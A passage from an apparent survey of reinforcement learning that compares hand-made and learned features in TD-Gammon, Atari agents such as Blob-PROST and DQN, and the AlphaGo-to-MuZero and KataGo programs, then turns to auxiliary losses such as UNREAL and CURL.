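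Other work proves when a network can recover particular features. In Pong, reward alone cannot separate the heights of the ball and paddle from mixtures of the two. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, use the effects of actions instead. Comparing "up" with "stay" would isolate the paddle's height, because the two actions immediately differ in where the paddle goes. They prove that, under certain conditions, training can recover every separately controllable variable, up to relabelling and rescaling. Among other conditions, the observation must determine the state, the learned model must match the true dynamics, and each action's learned effect must involve at most one feature. They conjecture that their training method encourages this last property. In three small pixel-based tasks, the method recovered the controllable variables better than the alternatives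 they tested.

In most deep agents, learning the features removes the guarantees that TD will converge and that its error will stay within a known multiple of the smallest error the features allow. That smallest error also changes whenever the encoder does. Proofs that restore convergence, such as the one for TD with layer normalisation, depend on particular changes to the network or the training.

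Hand-made features lack some of the guarantees that people might associate with them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem covers evaluating one fixed policy, and they state that it does not apply to an agent that keeps changing its policy to follow its latest estimates. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists cases in which Q-learning and related methods diverge or alternate between the best and worst policies available. Designers also usually cannot calculate the smallest error that a set of features allows, because that requires knowing the true values. The exponential lower bounds apply to both hand-made and learned features.

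## Comparisons of hand-made and learned features on the same games

Researchers cannot tell from theory whether hand-made or learned features will work better on a particular game, so they have tried both, first in backgammon and later in Atari games.

### Backgammon with and without expert features

TD-Gammon grew out of experiments on whether a network could learn backgammon with no built-in knowledge of good play. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player can hit a lone enemy checker, sending it back to the far end of the board, or build blockades. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro first gave networks only the raw board: the number of checkers each side had at each location and whose turn it was. Each network estimated White's chance of winning and played both sides, choosing the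 move with the best estimate for the side to move. TD learning adjusted its weights.

Before training, such a network won about 1 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a program typical of commercial software. Human beginners win about 40 per cent and experts about 75 per cent. Tesauro also trained networks on a database of expert play. His earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from experts with the help of hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade or the probability of being hit. Finally, he gave Neurogammon's features to networks that learned from self-play. The table shows the percentage of games the best networks won against Gammontool.

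| Training | Raw board only | With hand-made features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert play | 59.4 | 65 (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2 | 73 |

A network trained by self-play on the raw board equaled Neurogammon, splitting 10,000 games evenly. The features seem to add six or seven percentage points with either kind of training, but the self-play comparison does not isolate their effect because the network with features was also larger and trained longer. It had 80 hidden units and played over 300,000 games, while the best raw-board network had 40 units and played 200,000. Tesauro found that larger networks and longer training helped in both cases.

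The raw-board network also learned its own features. One hidden unit mainly tracked who was ahead in the race, and another tracked Black's chances of a successful attack.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that TD-Gammon 1.0 and every later version were built on the networks with hand-made features. The program that came close to the world's best players therefore did not learn from the raw board alone. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The later versions also had more training and searched ahead before moving, so their improvement does not measure the value of the features.

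Even with expert features, TD-Gammon could still rate moves differently from human experts. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a checker to an exposed point. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and top players switched to that move after some tournament successes.

Backgammon may also be unusually easy to learn from raw inputs. Tesauro found that the networks first learned a linear function of the board, which already played better than a typical human beginner. He expected a linear function to work less well in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on where the other pieces are.

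### Atari features before DQN

Atari screens present the same difficulty, as the ball and paddle in Pong showed. Early work used the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that offers dozens of Atari games as tests for general agents, and looked for features that would suit any of them. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, describe five feature sets:

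- Basic divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles. For each tile and each of the console's 128 colours, one feature records whether that colour is present, which gives 28,672 features.
- BASS adds pairs of Basic features, such as red in one particular tile and yellow in another.
- DISCO tries to detect and classify objects, then infer their positions and velocities.
- LSH applies a hashing method to the raw screen, so that similar screens tend to share features.
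- Contingency awareness extends Basic by identifying the parts of the screen that the agent controls.

Agents combined these features in a linear value estimate and learned the weights with Sarsa(λ), an on-policy algorithm related to Q-learning. The 2013 DQN scored higher than all of these agents on the seven games it was tested on. The table gives average scores, with the best of the first four feature sets in the second column.

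| Game | Best of four sets | Contingency awareness | DQN (2013) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

A Pong game ends at 21 points, so the linear agents lost almost every rally and DQN won almost every one. Mnih and colleagues argued that the hand-made features had an advantage because they removed the background and treated each colour separately. In many Atari games each type of object has its own colour, so a map of one colour is close to a map of one kind of object. The only hand-engineered system that beat DQN on any game used an object detector and an evolved network. Its best episode of Space Invaders scored 1,720, compared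 with 1,075 for DQN's best.

The amount of training is hard to compare because the linear agents trained for 5,000 or 10,000 episodes and DQN for 10 million frames. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in many games better play makes episodes longer, so an agent that improves early gets more experience from the same number of episodes.

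### Fixed features modelled on DQN

In 2015, a version of DQN with an extra convolutional layer and 200 million frames of training reached at least 75 per cent of a human player's score in 29 of 49 games. Liang and colleagues noted that the network's structure already contained a good deal of domain knowledge. They asked how much of DQN's success came from that structure, and how much from the features it learned for each game. To find out, they wrote three feature sets that copied general properties of the network one at a time:

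- B-PROS adds relative position to Basic. Each new feature records whether two colours appear anywhere on the screen at a given offset, such as yellow three tiles below red.
- B-PROST adds short-term motion, using offsets between the current screen and the screen five frames earlier.
- Blob-PROST adds simple object detection. It groups nearby pixels of the same colour into a blob, then applies the same offsets to the positions of blobs.

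In Pong, B-PROS has a separate feature for each offset between ball and paddle, and B-PROST can show which way the ball is moving. These features come from a general list of every colour pair and offset, not one written for Pong. The list has about 6.9 million entries for B-PROS, 20.6 million for B-PROST and 114.7 million for Blob-PROST. Most never occur in a given game, so the agent can ignore them.

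Liang and colleagues first tested B-PROS after 5,000 training episodes, the same number that the earlier feature sets had received. It averaged 4.9 in Pong and beat Basic, BASS, DISCO and LSH in 41 of 53 games. They then gave all three new sets 200 million frames, with 24 independent trials per game, and scored each trial by its average over 499 episodes after learning had stopped. The table shows some of the averages beside the single score reported for the 2015 DQN.

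| Game | B-PROS | B-PROST | Blob-PROST | DQN (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 | 401.2 |
| Q*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 | 10,596 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 | 6,012 |
| Star Gunner | 1,355 | 1,020 | 1,228 | 57,997 |
| Frostbite | 1,975 | 2,383 | 3,390 | 328 |
| Gravitar | 778 | 789 | 1,232 | 307 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 300 | 346 | 778 | 0 |

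Motion helped most consistently, with B-PROST scoring higher than B-PROS in 40 of the 49 games. Blobs had more mixed results, with Blob-PROST significantly better than B-PROST in 23 games and significantly worse in 14. In Asterix, Blob-PROST scored about half as much as B-PROST, and Liang and colleagues suggest that it may have merged separate objects into one blob.

### Blob-PROST against DQN

Liang and colleagues could not compare Blob-PROST with DQN directly, because the 2015 results had several flaws:

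- DQN had one training run per game. The reported standard deviation described how one trained policy's score varied between episodes, not how results varied between training runs.
- The reported score came from the best weights found during training, which the researchers had tested every 4 million frames. A run that improved and then collapsed would still look successful.
- DQN received only the actions that had an effect in each game, and its training episodes ended whenever it lost a life. Both are game-specific information that earlier agents did not use.
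- The hand-made features in the comparison had far less training data.

Agents that use linear estimates can also collapse during training. In the driving game Up 'n Down, many Blob-PROST agents improved steadily and then lost most of their ability. The best trial scored 41,258, while the median was 3,717.

The other two advantages may have mattered less. Blob-PROST did slightly better against DQN when it had all 18 actions than when it had the reduced set. Machado and colleagues cite later work reporting that ending episodes when a life is lost could harm performance.

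Liang and colleagues ranked the 24 Blob-PROST trials in each game by score. The middle trial beat DQN's reported score in 21 of 49 games, and the best trial in 32. DQN reached 75 per cent of the human score in 29 games, the middle Blob-PROST trial in 20, and the best in 34.

The best-trial comparison favours Blob-PROST because it sets the best of 24 trials against a single DQN trial. If the two methods were equally good in every game, and DQN's score came from an ordinary run, Blob-PROST would have the highest of the 25 scores 24 times out of 25, so its best trial should have won about 47 of the 49 games. It won 32, and in the other 17 none of its trials matched DQN. Part of this gap may arise because DQN was evaluated with its best weights and Blob-PROST with its final ones. Liang and colleagues judged Blob-PROST competitive but "likely slightly worse overall".

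Blob-PROST's learning settings were tuned on nine of the games, but this does not seem to have given it an advantage over DQN. Its middle trial beat DQN in only two of those nine games, compared with 19 of the other 40.

Machado and colleagues later ran both methods on 60 games, with five trials for DQN and 24 for Blob-PROST. Each method did better than the other in the same number of games. Their protocol removed much of the earlier unfairness. They recommended giving agents all the actions, ending episodes only when the game was over, and using "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. The original Atari games are deterministic, so without some randomness an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves.

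### General form or particular features

Liang and colleagues concluded that the general properties of DQN's features may matter more than the specific features it learns in each game. The steady gains from encoding relative position and motion and the even result in the later rerun both support this. An agent could reach DQN's level in many games without learning any new features.

The scores for individual games make the conclusion less convincing. If both agents succeeded because their features had the same general form, they should tend to succeed in the same games. Although the agents were nearly equal across all 49 games, DQN scored about 47 times as much as Blob-PROST in Star Gunner, and Blob-PROST scored about ten times as much as DQN in Frostbite. Liang and colleagues observe that DQN did especially well in shooting games and in games like Breakout that require a view of the whole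 screen. In Breakout, a feature that relates only two objects cannot represent the absence of a whole column of bricks.

Blob-PROST also leaves the agent a lot to learn about each game. Its list contains so many colour pairs and offsets that learning the weights amounts to selecting the few relations that matter. In Pong these include the offset between the colours of the ball and the paddle, and they differ in other games. The experiment shows that a designer can write a list of candidate features without knowing the game, but the agent still has to acquire game-specific knowledge through its weights.

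Liang and colleagues tested what another agent could do without learned features. They did not examine or replace the features inside DQN, and DQN may have relied on something other than what their agent used.

Blob-PROST is general across Atari games, but its formulas also contain a great deal of human knowledge, including knowledge about Atari. Its designers took its three additions from DQN's architecture, and blobs suit Atari graphics, where an object is often a solid patch of one colour. Liang and colleagues say that objects in more natural images would consist of several separate blobs.

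### Atari results since 2015

Deep agents have since far outperformed the 2015 DQN. By 2020, Agent57 had passed the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual set. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) attributes this to Agent57's combination of population-based training, episodic memory and distributed learning.

Current scores depend heavily on the scale. Researchers usually set random play at 0 per cent and a human with about two hours of practice at 100 per cent. On this scale, the 2015 DQN scored about 1,330 per cent in Breakout, where the human scored only 31.8 points, and about 26 per cent in Seaquest. A few games like Breakout can therefore dominate an average. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an average of 11,236 per cent for the agent LBC. When 100 per cent is set at the human world record instead, LBC's average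 is 76.67 per cent, and no agent had passed 80 per cent.

Results on modest hardware have also improved. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) added a form of memory called RISE to Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), an agent that extends Rainbow. After 200 million frames, RISE had raised BTR's average score over the middle half of the results by 35.6 per cent. Clark et al. know of no better algorithm that can finish training within a day on one high-end desktop computer.

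Blob-PROST scored roughly the same as DQN. Rainbow improved on DQN, and Clark and colleagues report that BTR generally scores much higher than Rainbow. This suggests that Blob-PROST is well behind BTR for the same number of frames, though the comparison is indirect because the protocols differ.

Recent studies mostly compare deep agents with each other. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten games in which progress has been slow because rewards are hard to find or to trace back to the actions that earned them. It compares Wayfarer with Rainbow, IQN and DreamerV3, which all learn their features. Neither this comparison nor the main results of Clark and colleagues include a linear agent with hand-made features, so they provide no evidence that a fixed feature set has kept pace, but they also do not test how well a newer set would do.

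### Compute, data, algorithm and features

Agent57 and DQN both used learned features, and much of the difference between them lies in memory, exploration and the amount of computation. The lead of recent agents therefore does not measure the value of learned features alone.

Training two methods on the same number of frames can take different amounts of computing time. On the same type of processor, Liang and colleagues measured about 20 frames per second for DQN and 280 to 1,500 for Blob-PROST, so 200 million frames would take DQN about 116 days and Blob-PROST between 1.5 and 8 days. On a graphics processor, DQN ran at about 330 frames per second, or roughly a week per run. A researcher without a graphics processor could have used the computing time DQN needed to train Blob-PROST on many more frames or run many more trials of it.

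The learning algorithms also differed, since Blob-PROST used Sarsa(λ), which passes each error back to earlier estimates as the game proceeds, while DQN learned from its replay memory. Liang and colleagues suggest two explanations for DQN's weakness in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The rewards may produce too small a signal to train both the features and the policy, or replay may seldom pick the few experiences that matter. The scores fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the weakness comes from feature learning or from the algorithm.

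A cleaner experiment changes only the features. Comparing B-PROS with B-PROST does this for two hand-made sets. Clark and colleagues did something similar with RISE, a deep agent that processes the current screens with a learned encoder but represents its memory of the last 160 observations with features that stay fixed throughout training. In tests on five games, they filled this memory with shrunken images, features from networks trained on photographs, or stored outputs of the agent's own encoder.

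Every version with the memory outperformed BTR without it. Features from networks trained on photographs worked better than shrunken images, the option closest to a hand-made formula. They also worked slightly better than the agent's own features, which were learned from the game but were at a disadvantage because the agent's encoder kept changing after it had stored them. Features learned from unrelated photographs were therefore good enough for the memory, though the agent still learned its features for the current screen from the game.

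## Experiments that remove human knowledge

The Blob-PROST experiments added hand-made features to an agent one group at a time. Other researchers have instead removed human knowledge from systems that already played well. The best-known example is a series of four game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2016 and 2019.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Plaat writes that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years and that experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one.

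AlphaGo's networks began by imitating moves from human games. Their input was 48 planes, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. Some planes showed where the stones were, and others held hand-engineered features such as a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The table shows what DeepMind removed at each later step.

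| Program | What DeepMind removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Starting point | Human games, 48 input planes, rules, board symmetries, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made Go features, leaving 17 planes | Rules, board symmetries, tree search |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetries and search settings tuned for Go | Rules, tree search, inputs laid out like the board |
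| MuZero (2019) | The rules inside the search | Tree search, convolutional networks, a real game to practise on |

All four programs use Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, each program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that it has seldom tried or that its network rates highly. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches, then plays a move that it explored often.

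In AlphaZero, the search also trains the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss as

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. The vector π gives the share of search simulations spent on each move, and p gives the network's move probabilities. The last term keeps the weights small. If the search spent 70 per cent of its simulations on a move to which the network had given a probability of 40 per cent, training raises that probability.

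This is a much stronger signal than DQN received. The value target is the actual result and contains no estimate. The search also supplies a move distribution to imitate at every turn, much as the controllers supplied actions in the robot experiments.

Each step in the series changed other things besides human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero also replaced AlphaGo's separate networks for moves and values with a single deeper one, so its greater strength does not isolate the effect of removing the 48 planes. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It did not use the symmetries of the board, which AlphaGo Zero had used by training on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. But it also updated its network continually instead of waiting for a new version to beat the old one, and it generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised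 chips. The match shows that AlphaZero could reach this level without the symmetries, but not whether they would still have helped. It also does not show which program was stronger after full training, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer than three days.

In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Stockfish evaluated positions with a weighted sum of hand-made features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, which has the same form as the linear estimate θ·φ(s). However, the programs also differed in hardware and search. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000.

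The search may have been essential for the learned features to succeed. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs with neural networks could not compete with programs that used faster, hand-made evaluations when both used alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess. Alpha-beta assumes each side plays its best move, so one badly overestimated position can determine which move the program chooses. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so some of the network's errors can cancel out.

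### AlphaZero's remaining domain knowledge

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero had no domain knowledge except the rules. Their methods section gives a fuller list:

- The inputs and moves are arranged in planes that match the grid of the board.
- The search uses perfect knowledge of the rules to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it.
- The rules also determine what the planes contain, including castling rights, repeated positions and the ways pieces can move.
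- The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random exploration.
- Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) games that exceed a maximum length count as draws, and the designers based that limit on how long games usually last.

The number of input planes is a poor measure of how much human knowledge a network receives. AlphaZero used 17 planes for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi, so its chess network received more planes than AlphaGo's 48. But 112 of the chess planes record the pieces and repetitions in the last eight positions, and the other seven hold facts such as castling rights. A player needs this information to apply the rules, and the current board doesn't always show it. A network can work out liberties in Go, however, from the arrangement of the stones.

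Silver and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero needed to be given information about how moves relate to the board. For chess and shogi, they replaced the planes that encoded moves with a flat list, which lacked this information. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical. Researchers who later inspected AlphaZero's network found human chess concepts in it, which suggests that training had recovered some of the knowledge that Stockfish's designers wrote by hand.

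### Learning a model instead of using the rules

The largest item on the list is the use of the rules during search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed it by training three connected networks:

- A representation network turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
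- A prediction network estimates the value of a hidden state and the probability of each move.

MuZero searches entirely within these hidden states, so in chess it does not compute the board position that would follow each move. Training unrolls the model for five steps along a game that MuZero has played and compares its predictions with the actual rewards, the action probabilities from the search and the later results. Like DQN's features, the hidden states only have to produce the right predictions. They do not have to match the true board or contain enough information to reconstruct it.

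In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, even though its networks had 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. The learned model also still performed well in Go when searches lasted ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

MuZero still trained on the real game, in a simulator that enforced the rules and determined the winner. Knowledge of the rules therefore still entered through the simulator, one of the seven entry points, but no longer through the search.

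MuZero is also unusually good evidence that one design can serve many tasks. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human score after 20 billion frames. R2D2, the best earlier agent, had reached 1,921 per cent after 37.5 billion. But Schrittwieser and colleagues changed some settings between board games and Atari, including the loss function and the number of simulations per search.

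Learned features only partly explain these results. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning and trained without search. This agent performed as well as R2D2 but learned much more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score. They suggest that search provides a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's noisy and biased targets.

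### Replacing the standard Atari settings

On Atari, MuZero used the same four-frame action repeats as DQN. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether agents need such human choices. They built an actor-critic agent with adaptive replacements for four of these choices, then swapped the fixed versions back in one at a time. Each agent trained on 57 games, with eight runs per game.

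| Component | Fixed choice | Adaptive replacement | Better on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action repeats | Four | The agent chooses, up to six | Fixed, very slightly |
| Discount factor γ | One tuned value | Training adjusts γ | Adaptive, slightly |
| Reward scale | Clip large rewards | Normalise returns (PopArt) | Fixed, clearly |
| Image processing | Small grey images, four at a time | Full-size colour images and a network with memory | Adaptive |

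The method adjusts γ by estimating how a small change in it would have affected the agent's undiscounted return on the next batch of experience. The resulting values of γ varied widely between games. An agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. This horizon grew to almost 1,000 steps or more in the tank game Robotank and shrank in the basketball game Double Dunk.

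PopArt keeps a running average and spread of the returns and trains the network on normalised values. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the last layer so that the network's unnormalised predictions stay the same. Unlike clipping, PopArt preserves differences in the size of rewards. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping performed better because scoring often is a good goal in many Atari games. In some games, such as Centipede, clipping left the agent stuck with a poor policy and PopArt did much better.

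An agent with neither kind of reward scaling did very badly, as did one without discounting. The human choices therefore served necessary functions, even where a learned component could replace them.

Hessel and colleagues then tested both complete agents, one adaptive and one with all the usual Atari choices, on 28 simulated physical control tasks without further tuning. They changed the agents only by removing the convolutional layers, because these observations were lists of numbers instead of images, and letting the policy output continuous actions. The adaptive agent did much better on average and rarely did worse on an individual task. It also did better overall than an earlier agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks.

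The rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them to the range −1 to 1 would have no effect. The fixed agent's poor transfer must therefore have come from its other settings or from the lack of a method for scaling long-run returns. In all but one task, the observations revealed the full state of the environment, so the transfer test is evidence about general settings and hardly tests visual feature learning.

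### Go features that still speed up learning

KataGo, an open-source Go program, follows AlphaZero's approach but puts some human knowledge back in. It starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gave its network hand-made inputs that included:

- the number of liberties of each group with three or fewer
- whether a player can capture stones in a ladder, a long chain of forced threats that can cross the whole board
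- areas that the opponent can never capture, even if the owner keeps passing

KataGo also has training targets specific to Go. AlphaZero's network is trained to predict the winner, while KataGo's also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone does not show where the mistake was, but the ownership predictions will have large errors in that corner and small ones elsewhere.

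Wu removed one component at a time and trained each version for about two days. The table gives each version's Elo rating after the same amount of computation, and how much more training it needed than the full system to reach the same rating. A player rated 100 Elo points higher than an opponent should score about 64 per cent.

| Component removed | Type | Elo | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
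| None | | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score targets | Go-specific | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | General | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Go features and minor optimisations | Go-specific | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Varying the length of searches | General | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration with corrected move targets | General | 1276 | 1.25× |

Without its Go features, KataGo was 161 Elo points weaker and would have won about 28 per cent of games against the full version. Wu also removed two small optimisations that shorten the end of the game, which may explain part of this gap. Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeds without such features but is "far from obsoleting them".

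If the savings multiply, the two Go-specific components together reduced the cost of training about 2.6 times, compared with 3.6 times for the four general ones. The whole system needed about 1.4 GPU-years of training to overtake ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero's method that had used about 74. Most of that saving therefore came from sources other than hand-made features. (Adversaries trained to exploit KataGo have since beaten it, so its ratings describe its strength against ordinary opponents.)

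### Chess and WallGo

Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, tested hand-engineered inputs in an AlphaZero-style chess program. They added 15 input planes, including the difference in material, the pieces giving check, and whether the players have bishops on opposite colours. They also removed the colour to move and the move number from the inputs. The new version gained 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo points.

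In principle, the network could have computed every added feature from its existing inputs. Adding the features hardly changed its accuracy at predicting moves (58.63 to 58.67 per cent), but it improved the network's predictions of game results. Czech and colleagues also report a larger gain of 180 points, which includes the effect of a new way of training the value estimate and so does not measure the features alone.

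These networks learned from about a million games between strong human players. AlphaZero generated 44 million chess games through self-play, and a network with that much data might learn to count material without help. The program was also well below the top level. A related engine by the same group had a tournament rating of 3279, compared with 3625 for Stockfish, so the same features might help the strongest engines less.

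Many of the features that helped in Go and chess summarise the whole board. A ladder in Go can run from one corner to the opposite corner, and material in chess is a total over all 64 squares. Small convolutional filters need several layers to combine information from distant parts of the board. Global pooling, which gives parts of the network averages and maxima over the whole board, reduced the training KataGo needed by about as much as its Go features did. Some hand-made features may therefore help mainly by making up for a weakness in the architecture. Testing the chess features in networks with and without global pooling could check this.

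The most recent evidence comes from *WallZero* (Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues, 2026), which trained an AlphaZero-style program to play WallGo, a game from a 2025 television series. On a 7 × 7 board, players move a stone up to two steps and then build a wall beside it, trying to enclose more territory than the opponent. Chen and colleagues trained four versions for about 456 GPU-hours each and had every pair play 1,000 games. The table gives each version's average win rate against the other three in games that started from an empty board.

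| Inputs | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Stones, walls and player to move | 10.65% |
| Plus territory | 27.05% |
| Plus reachable squares | 79.43% |
| Plus recent history | 82.87% |

Two planes showing which squares each player could reach in one turn made by far the largest difference. But each of these networks had only one block of layers, compared with AlphaZero's 20, and working out what a stone can reach around walls takes several steps. A deeper network might have learned to work this out without the extra planes. Chen and colleagues later trained a ten-block network that won all eight of its games against two professional Go players, but it used the full set of features, and they did not train a ten-block version without them.

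### Sutton's bitter lesson and Marcus's objection

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton argued that researchers add human knowledge because it helps within the span of a project, but that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He recommended building in only methods that can discover things like space, objects and symmetries, rather than people's ideas about them.

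The KataGo result fits the short-term half of this argument. If the price of computation halves every two years, waiting less than three years gives the same saving as KataGo's 2.6-fold gain in efficiency. But cheaper computation also helps programs with hand-made features, so Sutton's long-run claim holds only if the advantage of those features shrinks as training continues. Wu's ablations stopped after two days, whereas KataGo's main run lasted 19. Wu reports that the ownership and score targets still helped at the end of the short runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional. Nobody in these studies trained versions with and without the hand-made features until both stopped improving. The experiment with a flat list of chess moves comes closest to such a test, and it found that the built-in structure affected how fast the program learned but hardly changed its final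 strength.

A year before Sutton's essay, Marcus (2018) objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning from a blank slate. He pointed out that people had built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the rules, the structure of the board and, in AlphaGo Zero, the board's symmetries. The 2015 Atari agent had no tree search or game rules, and Marcus assumed that it could not have mastered Go. He concluded that the newer programs succeeded partly because they contained more built-in structure, and that they illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

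DeepMind's experiments weaken parts of this case. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries even in Go, where they are valid, and MuZero later replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model and still matched AlphaZero. Marcus also noted that these programs could not play on boards of another size without retraining. KataGo can play on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, but Wu had to design for this by training it on many sizes and scaling some of its layers to the width of the board.

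Tree search has been harder to remove. Every program in the series used it, and removing it from MuZero in Ms. Pac-Man, along with the objective that depended on it, greatly reduced the final score. Czech and colleagues mention a later network that played chess at grandmaster level without searching, but it had learned from position evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching. Marcus and Sutton would probably both see the importance of search as support for their views. Marcus treats it as built-in structure, while Sutton's example of a general method is the massive search that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

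Convolution is a harder case for Sutton because it builds in an assumption about space. Marcus predicted that DeepMind could not match its results in similar training time without convolution or something equivalent. None of DeepMind's board-game programs tested this. Czech and colleagues compared convolutional chess networks with vision transformers of similar speed. Vision transformers do not restrict each layer to neighbouring squares. The pure transformer was the weakest program in their tournament, and a mixture of the two designs did slightly better than convolution alone. Czech and colleagues attribute the transformer's poor result mainly to the amount of computation it needs, and note that the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, were getting promising results from transformers.

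## Experiments on what makes learned features good or bad

In AlphaZero and MuZero, search supplied a detailed training target at every move. An agent that does not search has to learn its features mostly from rewards, which are often rare. Researchers therefore add auxiliary objectives to train the same encoder:

L = L_RL + λL_aux

L_RL is the usual loss for the values or the policy, and λ sets the weight of the extra loss. KataGo's ownership predictions are trained with an extra loss of this kind, but they suit only Go. Most research has looked for extra losses that could help in any task.

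### Predicting rewards and controlling pixels

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built an agent called UNREAL by adding three losses to the actor-critic method A3C:

- **Pixel control.** The agent divides the image into a grid and learns a separate Q-function for each cell. The reward for a cell is the amount by which its pixels change. UNREAL never acts on these Q-functions, but learning them requires features that show what its actions do.
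- **Reward prediction.** From three recent frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- **Value replay.** The agent trains its value function again on stored experience.

Half of the examples used to train the reward predictor end in a reward, however rare rewards are during play. A value function trained on these examples would predict rewards far too often. The reward predictor can safely be trained on them because the agent doesn't use its output to choose actions or estimate values.

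Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL in Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D tasks. Some are mazes where the agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and 10 for reaching a goal. UNREAL averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for A3C, and learned about ten times faster than A3C. It also beat a version of A3C with an added loss for reconstructing the image.

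Pixel control assumes that large visual changes tend to mark important events. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that if the pixel control loss has too much weight, it will bias the features towards whatever changes the pixels most. If Pong had a moving pattern in the background, the loss could bias the features towards the pattern instead of the ball.

### Comparing images and predicting features

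Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise two altered copies of the same observation. *CURL* (2020) brought this method to reinforcement learning. It crops each image twice at random and encodes one crop as a "query" q and the other as a "key" k₊. The keys of the other images in the batch serve as wrong answers:

L = −log [exp(q·Wk₊) / Σⱼ exp(q·Wkⱼ)]

W is a learned matrix, and the sum covers the right key and all the wrong ones. If the right key scores 2 and three wrong keys each score 0, the fraction is 7.39/10.39, or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If all four keys scored the same, the loss would be 1.39. Training therefore makes the features of each image similar across crops and different from those of other images. *Depth-CUPRL* (2022) later adapted the method to drones that navigate by depth images.

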